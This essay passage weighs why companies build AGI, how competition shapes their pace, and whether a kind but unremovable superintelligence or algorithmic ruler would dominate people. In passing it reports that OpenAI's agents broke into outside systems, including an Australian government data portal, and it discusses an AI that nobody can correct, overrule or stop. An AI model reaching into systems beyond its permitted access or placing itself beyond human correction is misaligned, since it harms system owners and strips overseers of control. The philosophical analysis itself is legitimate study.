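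The incident channel is just as vague. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

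The results so far fit the security dilemma, because the two governments accepted measures that required little of them, while Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the summit and Beijing threatened to retaliate. But the results would also fit two governments that each wanted to dominate the other, since such governments could accept a hotline or make a promise that nobody can check without giving up anything.

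The channel could become a better test the first time somebody needs it. OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal, without anyone at the company intending it. If American agents did the same to a Chinese hospital or power company, Washington would have to decide whether to admit it before the Chinese found out. Admitting it would be embarrassing and would reveal something about what American models can do, so doing it anyway would give Beijing some real evidence of Washington's intentions. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

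## Whether competition explains more than motives do

Perhaps none of these motives matters very much. If companies that slow down lose their customers to companies that don't, then after a few years the leaders will be the ones that didn't slow down, whether their founders were kind, vain or frightened. The founders may have had plenty of motives, but we could have predicted this result without knowing them.

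### Dafoe's selection argument

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, developed this idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is roughly the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims, but Dafoe wanted to defend what is true in it. His explanation, which he calls "military–economic adaptationism", starts from the fact that societies differ in their technology and in how they organise themselves around it. The richer and better armed ones spread, while the others copy them, shrink or lose wars. Competition can therefore push societies to develop in much the same way, even if nobody wanted them to.

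Dafoe doesn't claim that this always happens, and the most important condition is scale. Across continents and centuries, competition may leave little room for choice, but someone who studies a single factory for ten years, as Noble did, will see managers and workers making real decisions. The argument also seems to hold only if the technology adds a lot to wealth or power, competitors can hurt those who go without it, and nobody is strong enough to stop the competition.

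In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad use evidence on how states adopt technology to argue that leaders who face more competition do more to speed adoption, because they fear attack or coercion. They also note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. Their theory may therefore explain why a country would copy AGI, but it is less help in explaining why anyone set out to invent it.

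Japan is the usual example of a society that held back from using a technology. Its warlords had adopted guns so eagerly that about 30% of the troops who invaded Korea in 1592 belonged to firearm units. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then restricted gunmaking. Workshops in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by the end of the century. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) treats this as proof that people can turn back a technology.

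The proof is weaker than it looks, since 150,000 to 200,000 guns probably stayed in circulation, and farmers used many of them against deer and boar. More importantly, the shoguns had already ended the competition by defeating the rival lords, making them live in the capital every other year, and keeping their families there as hostages. So Japan fits Dafoe's argument quite well.

Competition returned when American warships arrived in Japan in 1853. According to Koyama et al. (2018), Japan responded to the Western threat by building a stronger state and modernising, while China's response was more limited. Both governments could choose how to respond, but China's choice contributed to its defeat by Japan in 1895.

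Biological weapons are a better counterexample. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built an enormous programme. The United States stayed behind for about twenty years but was no weaker for it, mainly because it had nuclear weapons. Competitors can evidently hold back from a technology that adds little to their strength. This is little comfort about AI, because a better model can win customers within weeks.

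Competition can also make individuals matter more. The political scientists Bendor and Shapiro argue that selection in international politics has made tightly integrated militaries the main players, which leaves the international system more exposed to chance events than other policy areas. The same may be true of AI, where a handful of companies do most of the important work. One odd decision at OpenAI could change the whole industry, whereas odd decisions at a thousand small firms would largely cancel out.

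### How companies sort people by belief

Selection can also work on people. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why anyone would build something that might kill him. The cynical answer is that an OpenAI researcher expects the company to go ahead with or without him, so joining barely changes the risk and gets him a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps some power and fame. Musk gave a version of this answer in June 2025, when he said that AI was happening whether he built it or not and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

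Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is overdone. They suspect that most builders have grown used to the danger or have never really felt it. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, which is at least 10,000 times as high. Respectable professions can get used to unnecessary risks too. For more than two decades, anaesthetists tolerated a death rate over a hundred times today's, probably because it was low by the standards of medicine.

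But the comparison with bridges also supports the competition explanation. Contractors compete for work too, but a careful one can survive because every bidder has to meet the same building code. AI companies have no such code, so being cautious puts them at a greater disadvantage.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some people in 2015 already worried that aligning a superintelligence might be as difficult as launching a rocket, and "None of them founded OpenAI." If the people most alarmed by a project stay away from it, its founders will mostly be people who have convinced themselves that it will turn out fine. Yudkowsky and Soares are useful witnesses because they knew many of those involved, but they may be biased against people who ignored their advice.

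Hiring and resignations can strengthen this effect. Suppose 2,000 people are qualified to work at an AI company, and half of them think building AGI is reckless. If 40% of those who approve and 10% of those who disapprove take jobs there, the company starts with 400 supporters and 100 doubters. If 5% of the supporters and 20% of the doubters then resign each year, the supporters' share rises from 80% to 87% in three years, even though nobody has persuaded or ordered anyone to agree.

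There is little data on real departures. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI and that about 16 were left. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, against 67% of OpenAI's, and that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. These figures fit the sorting story, but they don't show what anyone believed, and people also change jobs for money or to escape a bad manager.

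Companies can also come to differ because people move to the ones that better match their views. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. His move presumably made OpenAI a little less cautious and Anthropic a little more cautious.

Shared belief is also hard to separate from shared interest. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft in November 2023, they were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Many probably admired him, but they also stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed.

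Investors sort companies in a similar way. People who believed AI was risky funded Anthropic's start, but much of the money for its growth came from investors with ordinary competitive motives. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI, led the company's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next one, worth $580 million. Both moved among people who took the risks of AI seriously. Amazon, which had commercial reasons to want a rival to OpenAI, later invested $8 billion.

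### Ideology, empire and hype

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that belief explains much more than this. They coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some members hope to improve on human beings, some expect machines to surpass humans, and some give great weight to the far future. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls these ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and DeepMind pursue AGI.

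*The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarised by Jaiswal (2025), draws its evidence from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. It traces AGI back to twentieth-century eugenicists, who developed transhumanism, and claims that their discriminatory attitudes persist. It also lists billionaires who accept some of the bundle's ideas, including Tallinn, Bankman-Fried, Musk and Altman, but concedes that not everyone trying to build AGI shares these views.

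The evidence about funding and influence is the strongest. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, but this is still a remarkable concession from OpenAI's chief executive. The link to eugenics is much less useful here, because we can't tell from an idea's origins why people hold it now.

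The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist himself, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the label lumps together people with opposed politics. Yudkowsky is the most awkward example, since he belongs to this world but wants governments to ban the technology. Shared beliefs can explain why he and the people building AGI all care about it, but something else must explain why they build it and he doesn't.

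Karen Hao, a journalist, gives more weight to power in *Empire of AI* (2025). She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and claimed a civilising mission as justification. She argues that the companies take writers' and artists' work as training data and rely on badly paid workers, such as the Kenyans who read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it. She interviewed around 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees, and found that many sincerely believed in the mission. These interviews make her book the best evidence of the three about what insiders think, although people who have left a company are often the most willing to talk about it.

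OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao's book. Before it appeared, Altman said he had taken part in only two books about the company, both by other writers, and complained that some people were intent on twisting things, which hardly answers her argument. A better objection is that her comparison describes what the companies do to other people, all of which they could do out of greed, faith or fear of a competitor. Hao also insists that building ever larger models was a choice. If she is right, competition can't have forced OpenAI to take that path first, though it may well have forced others to follow.

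*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) focuses on investors. It uses "deep hype" to mean the promise of transforming civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can check such a promise, so the money keeps coming, whereas ordinary hype about a product due soon fades if the product disappoints. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, including what AGI is, when it will arrive, how it will earn money and whether it will kill everyone. The vagueness suits venture capitalists, who make large bets on companies without profits. Altman spent more than half his career in venture capital.

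Belsunces Gonçalves relies on public statements and documents, which are weak evidence of motive, and some of them don't fit his theory. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a prediction people can check quite soon. The paper also describes AGI as almost entirely speculative, which is hard to defend now that AI has apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis.

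Yudkowsky and Soares, whom such critics usually count among the promoters of AGI, partly agree with him. They suspect that in 2015 talented executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by saying that AI might end the world. But they recall that when they themselves said this was unacceptable, people mostly looked puzzled. Apparently, investors were willing to fund people who warned of the danger as long as those people were also starting a company.

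### Would other people have decided differently?

It is too easy to explain everything by competition. If a company hurries, one can say that competition was strong, and if it waits, that competition was weak. A fairer method is to compare how the same leader acted as competition changed, and how different leaders acted under the same competition.

Google's change of course on chatbots is a good example of competition explaining more than motives do. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA, but it kept LaMDA from the public, partly to protect the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Sundar Pichai ran Google throughout, and his motives probably didn't change much in those ten weeks, so the new competition is the likelier explanation.

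OpenAI nearly provided the opposite test in November 2023. After firing Altman, the board appointed Emmett Shear, who had said two months earlier that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. He lasted about three days and helped negotiate Altman's return. A chief executive evidently can't slow a company down if the staff and the main investor are ready to leave without him. But Shear inherited a crisis, so his failure doesn't show that Altman couldn't have slowed OpenAI if he had wanted to.

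The decisions below include some of the pauses and promises of 2026.

| Decision | Would other leaders have decided differently? | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Founding OpenAI in 2015 | Very likely | Nobody would have gone out of business by not building AGI |
| Google's release of Bard | Probably not | It followed a competitor's success |
| OpenAI's dropping of its profit cap | Probably not | Investors made their money conditional on it |
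| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Yes | Its rivals accepted them |
| OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 | Probably not | Its agents had got into outside systems |
| Anthropic's holding back of Mythos and later models | Probably | Google kept releasing models that autumn |
| OpenAI's silence about helping a rival finish | Unclear | Both competition and a change of mind would explain it |

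These are guesses, and Anthropic's restraint is the hardest to judge. Google may have thought its models were safer than Mythos, so its releases don't prove that it would have released Mythos. Anthropic also expected to sell shares, and buyers may have valued a reputation for caution. Still, a company that cared only about winning probably wouldn't have held its best model back for months.

Anthropic's restraint was also limited. Its later delays lasted weeks, and if they had been much longer, it could have lost its place near the front. Amodei and his colleagues decided whether to wait, but competition seems to have limited how long they could. On this evidence, competition explains most of the pace, and the leaders' decisions explain some of the terms, such as who gets to use a model and for what.

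Competition is much worse at explaining why anyone began. In 2015 plenty of rich technology companies showed little interest in AGI, and they did not fail because of it. Builders often say today that China would otherwise get there first, but that can't explain why they began either. People didn't give that reason when OpenAI began, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, and Altman's email to Musk was about Google.

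The founders' motives therefore affected the pace as well, because their entry into the race created much of the competition that now makes it hard to slow down. Without Musk's fear of Google, OpenAI might not exist, and without ChatGPT, Google might not have released its chatbot for years. Someone else might eventually have released one. But Musk and Altman would have lost very little by staying out in 2015, and neither could do much to stop the others by leaving now.

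## Whether a kind ruler leaves its subjects free

People have obvious reasons to fear a cruel ruler, such as Musk's imagined AI dictator, but it is less clear whether they should mind a kind one.

Suppose a town has good laws, honest courts and an elected council. The council hands all its powers to a new ruler, who keeps every law except the one about who can change the laws. The ruler charges the same taxes and decides every case as the town's judges would have. Nobody becomes richer or poorer or goes to prison because of the change. Do the townspeople have any reason to object?

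The new ruler could still differ from the council in three ways. The townspeople could vote the council out, but they may have no way to check the new ruler. The new ruler may also be a machine rather than a person, and may come from outside the town. If a foreign machine that nobody could remove took over, we couldn't tell which of these differences bothered us. So suppose for now that the new ruler is Clara, a wise and kind neighbour, and that the only difference is that nobody can remove or overrule her.

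### Pettit's account of domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued for some thirty years that people like Clara's subjects are unfree from the first night, before she has done anything. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree because he depended on the will of a master, or *dominus*, no matter how much the master let him do. In Pettit's 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold.

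1. The first agent is able to interfere with the second.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the second could otherwise make.

Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or deceiving someone about it. Clara could close the town's newspaper, fine its readers or falsely tell them that it had gone bankrupt. Pettit is mainly concerned with important choices, such as what to say, where to live and whom to do business with.

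"Arbitrarily" is the hardest word in the definition. In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them, so the word doesn't mean randomly or unreasonably. He now distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which nobody checks, from a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests a power to interfere badly. Clara's power is unchecked even if she always uses it well. A reader who misses this distinction might conclude that a good enough ruler can't dominate anyone.

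Pettit's standard example of someone who is unfree without being interfered with is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. The slave seems free on the rival view, whose best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, thought that freedom is the absence of interference and compared it to having open doors. Pettit (2024) replies in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that the doors may all be open while a doorkeeper stands ready to shut any of them. The slave can likewise act as he wants only because his master lets him. An employee whose boss could fire him for his political opinions, but never has, is in a milder version of the same position.

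Berlin himself supplied a good argument for this view. He pointed out that if freedom were just getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, a slave could free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone if freedom were just the absence of interference. Flattery might well improve the slave's life, but it is an odd way to become free, since free people don't need to flatter anyone to be left alone.

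Pettit also offers the eyeball test, a rough way to judge how much protection people need. They have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason, not on how they behave, since a brave slave may stare his master down and a timid citizen may look away from a harmless neighbour. It does not demand perfect security, and Pettit accepts that social disapproval is sometimes enough to keep a rich man from bullying a poor one. If the townspeople could reliably shame Clara out of misusing her power, they might pass the test, but then she would no longer be unchecked.

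### Why kindness might be enough

Liberal philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power reduces freedom only if someone is likely to use it. *Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) explains that they measure freedom by counting the combinations of actions open to a person, now and later, and weighting them by the probability that nobody will interfere. By this measure, an ordinary master reduces his slave's freedom because he will probably interfere sooner or later. In the meantime, the slave may be able to speak his mind, but not both speak his mind and avoid a beating. But if there is no chance that the master will interfere, his power does not reduce the slave's freedom.

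Kramer illustrates this with a giant, born in a village, who is strong and clever enough to enslave everyone there. She hates the idea and goes to live in some distant hills. Pettit's definition appears to require calling the villagers unfree, which does seem odd. Niko Kolodny, a critic of Pettit's, thinks the real complaint is about being someone's inferior, which happens when the stronger party uses or welcomes her greater power, or the weaker one submits to it. The giant neither uses nor welcomes her power, so the villagers need not be her inferiors. But Clara uses her power every day, so on Kolodny's account her subjects have a complaint that the villagers don't.

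The liberal measure of freedom also has an awkward result, because a slave freed from a generous master into poverty might have fewer options and so count as less free. Boccacci accepts the measure but argues that domination makes whatever freedom remains less valuable. A slave may be allowed to speak, worship and travel, but these permissions don't make him a free citizen or give him a free citizen's self-respect.

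Boccacci adds that a slave may find it hard to plan. In his example, a slave can have lunch now and coffee later, worth 5 and 15 to her, or coffee now and lunch later, worth 7 and 10. The first plan is worth more in total (20 rather than 17), but her master may call her away before the second item. If she has less than a 40% chance of being free later, she should start with the coffee. This is a real problem under a moody master, but a much smaller one under a kind and predictable master like Clara.

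Clara's rule also does worse by the liberal measure than it first appears, because nobody can remove her if she changes. Suppose an elected council has a 5% chance each year of turning oppressive, and voters then have a 25% chance each year of removing it. In the long run, the town will live under an oppressive council about a sixth of the time. Suppose Clara and the heirs she chooses have only a 1% chance each year of turning oppressive, but would then stay that way. In the nineteenth year, the town becomes more likely to have an oppressive ruler under Clara than under the council, and after a century that chance under Clara reaches 63%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who cares only about actual interference might still want a replaceable ruler as insurance. On Pettit's view, the town has already lost its freedom, even while Clara remains kind.

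### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that computers might one day take control and, if we were lucky, keep us as pets. Many researchers who worry about this have tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly, meaning well disposed to people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account to argue that their success would still be a disaster, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument is roughly as follows, leaving aside for now whether a machine can dominate anyone.

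1. We should want to be free.
2. We should therefore not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. We should therefore not want one to exist.

Of the premises, people who work on friendly AI are most likely to dispute the third. They can say, first, that a friendly AI would interfere only when it was good for us. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it could effectively resist.

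An AI might also consult us and then do what we decide, like a civil servant. Sparrow thinks this would help, but not enough. A free people's government must listen to its citizens and give up power if they remain unconvinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit it, so it could stop listening to us whenever it liked.

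The most difficult case for Sparrow is an AI built never to want to harm us, which he admits strains both Pettit's account and our ordinary ideas of free will. He thinks an AI that could harm us if it wanted to still dominates us, even if it never will want to. If its design makes wanting to harm us impossible, we might remain free. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether an AI limited in this way would be a genuine agent. It would also be dangerous to permanently fix the AI's idea of our interests, because that idea might be wrong.

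His doubt about agency is weak. Luck (2024) observes in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. The distinction between "will not" and "cannot" is more useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit holds that a powerful person's self-restraint doesn't reduce domination at all, unless something like a deep-seated neurosis makes him incapable of acting otherwise. Engineers would then have to determine whether an AI's friendliness was this kind of incapacity or merely a habit. That would be very hard to establish by watching it, because an AI that has always behaved well looks the same either way.

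Even if an AI truly could not harm people, they would still have no control over it. Suppose an AI that could not want to harm anyone decided that mountaineering was too dangerous and closed the Alps. Climbers might be safer, but they would have lost an important choice, with no way to get it back.

Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider doing AI research at all if it really might lead to superintelligence, and he calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction. That goes too far, because if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, it matters enormously whether it keeps us as pets or kills us. Ian Shapiro, another critic of Pettit's, makes a similar point with the example of a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but attacks only the black ones. On Pettit's account the bully may dominate the white children just as much, but the black children are obviously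 worse off. So domination can't be the only thing that matters about power, and a kind ruler is much better than a cruel one even if both dominate.

### Luck's reply

Luck replies by replacing the superintelligence in Sparrow's argument with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, which Swinburne thinks also makes God perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. So if a kind superintelligence dominates us, a good God would too, and Sparrow's premises imply that we should wish God did not exist. Anyone who hopes there is a God, including an atheist who would like to be wrong, must therefore reject one of the premises.

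Some people would accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God. But more importantly, hoping for a ruler isn't the same as making one. A woman who would be delighted to discover a good God could still object if a company proposed to build one and put it in charge of her. Swinburne's God is also good by nature and so could not go wrong, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on its training. Luck admits he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

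Luck rejects the first premise. He thinks we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us for the right reasons. He calls the right amount "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have under a ruler that would interfere only when it was right.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, people use AI to become extremely decadent and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck says the second future is better even though the AI in it dominates us.

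He is surely right about which future is better. But it seems better because it protects the aliens from us, and a follower of Pettit can agree that somebody should protect them. In a third future, people might set up a court to forbid wars of extermination, have the AI enforce its rulings and keep the power to replace the judges. Luck could answer that people who wanted the war badly enough would replace the judges first. This is a drawback of being able to overrule a ruler, since people can also do it when the ruler is right.

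In a fourth future, the aliens really are about to attack, but the AI mistakenly thinks that people are the aggressors and stops them from defending themselves, and nobody can correct it. Luck's story excludes this by stipulating that the AI is right. If we don't know in advance whether the AI will be right, we have to compare the danger of having a ruler nobody can correct with that of leaving people with nothing to stop them.

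There are compromises between the two. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, repeats Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up his drinks. If he can get the key back on a day's notice, his friend can interfere without becoming his master. An AI might be able to delay a war but not forbid it, much as Britain's House of Lords can delay most laws for about a year. This would stop people who were merely angry, but not those who still wanted the war after the delay.

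Luck's other example is parenthood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing this power entirely would destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Luck takes this to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He notes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he does not claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

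The analogy may help Sparrow more than Luck. Gheaus wants child-rearing to involve as little domination as possible. Courts, teachers and relatives can step in if parents are cruel, and children eventually grow up and can leave. We would worry much more about a parent, however loving, whom no outsider could stop and whose children never came of age. People living under a superintelligence would be in roughly those children's position.

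### Who decides what is rightful

Luck's idea of optimal freedom depends on someone deciding which interferences are right. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. He admits that other cases are borderline, but expects that a superintelligence would see the border much more clearly than we do.

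Suppose a superintelligence bans alcohol because it correctly calculates that this will save millions of lives, but most people still think adults should be allowed to drink. If the AI decides whether the ban is rightful, people are free to do only what the AI thinks they should be free to do. If the people decide and can enforce their decision, the AI no longer dominates them. A separate court could decide instead, but only if it could make the AI obey. Luck may be right that it would be good to live under a ruler who interferes only when it is right, but this doesn't help people judge whether they have such a ruler.

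In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that this problem gets worse as the ruler becomes more intelligent. Like Sparrow, he thinks that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions. He doubts that existing theory is enough to explain what it would mean to contest a decision when the people affected cannot follow the reasons for it.

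Rost compares a superintelligence with an independent central bank. Most citizens don't understand monetary policy, but legislators have economists to help them, can question the bankers, can see whether inflation is on target and can appoint new bankers. If the bankers explain themselves badly, the other checks still work. With a superintelligence, all of these checks could fail together, because each depends on people being able to evaluate its work. The European Commission's power over member states complicates the comparison, because institutions that people understand can also be hard to contest. National experts, the European Parliament and the courts can all check the Commission, yet critics complain that ordinary voters have little real chance to oppose what it does.

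Rost may place too much weight on understanding. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still refuse an operation, as long as the surgeon has to accept the refusal. But a superintelligence might understand people well enough to talk them out of refusing, and Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference. A right to refuse would therefore protect people only if they could also get advice from someone the AI did not control.

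Rost acknowledges another objection, that his result is built in from the start because he takes his standards from democratic theory and applies them to something that by definition is too clever to meet them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so he hasn't rigged them to produce failure. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence should have to meet standards designed for people. Someone who cares only about results would reject the standards, but would then need another way to find out whether the results were good. Rost suggests limiting a superintelligence to work whose results people can judge for themselves and having several AI systems check one another.

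### Kind companies and states

Sparrow's argument also applies to human masters. If a company has a superintelligence that reliably obeys it, the company has the power that Sparrow worries about, and its good intentions make no more difference than the AI's would. Brockman and Sutskever made much the same point in their 2017 letter to Musk.

Hamilton argues that technology companies already dominate people in a small way. Their algorithms can influence what users buy, what they believe and how they vote, while users have little power to hold the companies to account. In his example, a man shopping for an engagement ring has to hide his browsing so that advertisements don't spoil the surprise. Nobody at the company wishes him harm, but he still has to work around its power. This is much milder than slavery, because he can use another website or buy the ring in a shop. A company that controlled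 a superintelligence might leave people no such alternative.

An elected government would be safer than a company at first, because its citizens could vote it out. But leaders with the kind of obedient AI that Forethought describes might be able to stay in power after losing an election. Citizens could keep voting, but the result would count only as long as the leaders chose to respect it. People in other countries would be in a worse position from the beginning because they couldn't vote in that government's elections.

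Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI neglect this partly because they would have to question the power of the rich technologists who provide some of their funding, such as Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Musk. He may be right about some of these writers, but Yudkowsky, who helped make friendly AI a field of research, now wants governments to ban superintelligence, which is close to Sparrow's conclusion.

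The argument is most uncomfortable for builders who say they are racing to stop someone else from ruling the world. If such a builder thinks even a well-meaning rival would be a master, he has to admit that he would be one too. If he promises to share control after he wins, everyone else has to rely on him to keep his word, just as Clara's neighbours rely on her.

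## Whether it is different to be ruled by a machine

Clara's neighbours might have preferred a machine, which would have no friends to favour and no bad moods. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that handing parts of the law over to machines would make people freer and more equal. They have fairly modest systems in mind, such as cameras that issue traffic fines and software that detects tax fraud or decides who gets parole. All of these replace officials' discretion to decide cases as they see fit.

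### Freedom from officials

The argument builds on Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.

1. Only an agent with a will can dominate anyone.
2. Laws can't apply themselves, so officials need discretion, which lets them dominate the people whose cases they decide.
3. An automated system has no will.
4. If an automated system takes over an official's decision, people therefore lose one master and don't gain another.

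Sparks and Jayaram add two practical benefits. An automated system treats the same case the same way every time, so people can learn what it will do and plan their lives around it. People also don't need to flatter it or worry that they weren't polite enough.

Pettit disputes the second premise. He thinks discretion is acceptable if citizens can contest decisions and punish abuse, have good grounds for trusting the official, and have equal influence over laws that rest on reasons everyone can accept. Someone who loses under these conditions has just had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", a standard so vague that the authorities often defer to the officer. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone searched without consent will feel dominated. But if the authorities simply defer, citizens can't really contest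 the search, so the example doesn't meet Pettit's conditions and therefore doesn't refute them. Sparks and Jayaram are more convincing when they say that real governments rarely meet the conditions, especially the one about trust.

Automation doesn't remove the vagueness either. A computer can't search people on reasonable suspicion until someone decides what that means, perhaps that a camera has recorded them near three burglaries. The officer no longer has discretion, but whoever chose the number three exercised it, and that choice now applies to everyone.

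### Machines as tools

An obvious objection is that machines are only tools for the people who install them. Sparks and Jayaram reply first that even a selfish ruler dominates people less if he has to lay down rules in advance, because his subjects then know what to expect and don't have to win his favour in each case. Their second reply is that a democracy can control its machines as it controls its laws. Elected representatives can approve the system, designers can limit it to factors that everyone accepts as relevant, and citizens can appeal against its decisions. They admit that a system without these safeguards would merely carry out its creators' will, and they imagine a bank whose loan algorithm does this for the bankers.

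Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of both replies. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used software to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, so anyone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six could appear to have cheated. The government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

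The software was perfectly consistent, and no official's mood affected the sums. But people could hardly plan around a calculation they didn't know about, and many had great difficulty challenging it. Sparks and Jayaram can fairly say that Robodebt broke their conditions. But it also shows a drawback of consistency that they don't consider, which is that an unreasonable rule harms everyone it applies to, not just the people whose files reach one unreasonable official.

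### Standing below another person

Another objection is that domination doesn't require a will. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society, where the law would punish him for attacking a man but not for attacking a woman. He could overpower a man or a woman, but she thinks only the women are dominated, because society has given them a lower standing. If she is right, people could still be dominated by an official that had no will.

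Sparks and Jayaram respond that automation also helps if the problem is unequal standing. Officials may deliberately misread the law to favour people like themselves, whereas a machine has no ends of its own and can't act in bad faith. That is true, but a machine could still enforce a caste system without bad faith, so the reply works only if the laws are already fair.

Kolodny's complaint about being someone's inferior may not apply to machines at all. *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023) describes it as a basic complaint against being set beneath another natural person in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. People have this complaint about the state because it is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". The complaint can be weakened or removed if, for example, officials have no more discretion than their job requires and everyone has an equal opportunity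 to influence what they do.

The words "natural person" matter because Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank an individual below a company or a state, although the people who run it may be her superiors. He also sees an advantage in laws inherited from the dead, because we have no ongoing relationship with the dead and they can't look down on us. Sparks and Jayaram apply the same reasoning to machines. On this reasoning, a town ruled by a machine would be a bit like a town ruled by an ancient constitution, which everybody obeys without being anybody's inferior.

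Oddly, this means Kolodny's complaint would disappear just when people had lost all control, because a superintelligence that nobody could remove would leave them all equally powerless. He could still object if it hurt people or failed to help them, but if it were kind, he would have much less reason to object than Pettit would.

It is hard to know whether the complaint should extend to machines, because Kolodny doesn't derive it from anything more basic. Sharp considers this a gap in the theory. If inferiority is bad because it damages people's self-respect, a machine that judged them all day might do similar damage. If it is bad because people are social animals who care about their rank among their own kind, a machine probably wouldn't count. Hardly anyone now feels humiliated by losing to a chess computer, which fits the second explanation, but chess computers have no power over people's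 lives, unlike a machine that decides who gets a pension.

Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, accepts Kolodny's complaint but denies that automation resolves it. She agrees that algorithms may make rule more predictable and less discriminatory. But the people who deploy the algorithms still have power over everyone else, although automation limits how they can use it.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become the minister responsible for public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. The decree that formed his government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella. In December prosecutors accused the leaders of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. Whether or not the charges are true, bidders had reason to care who built and ran Diella.

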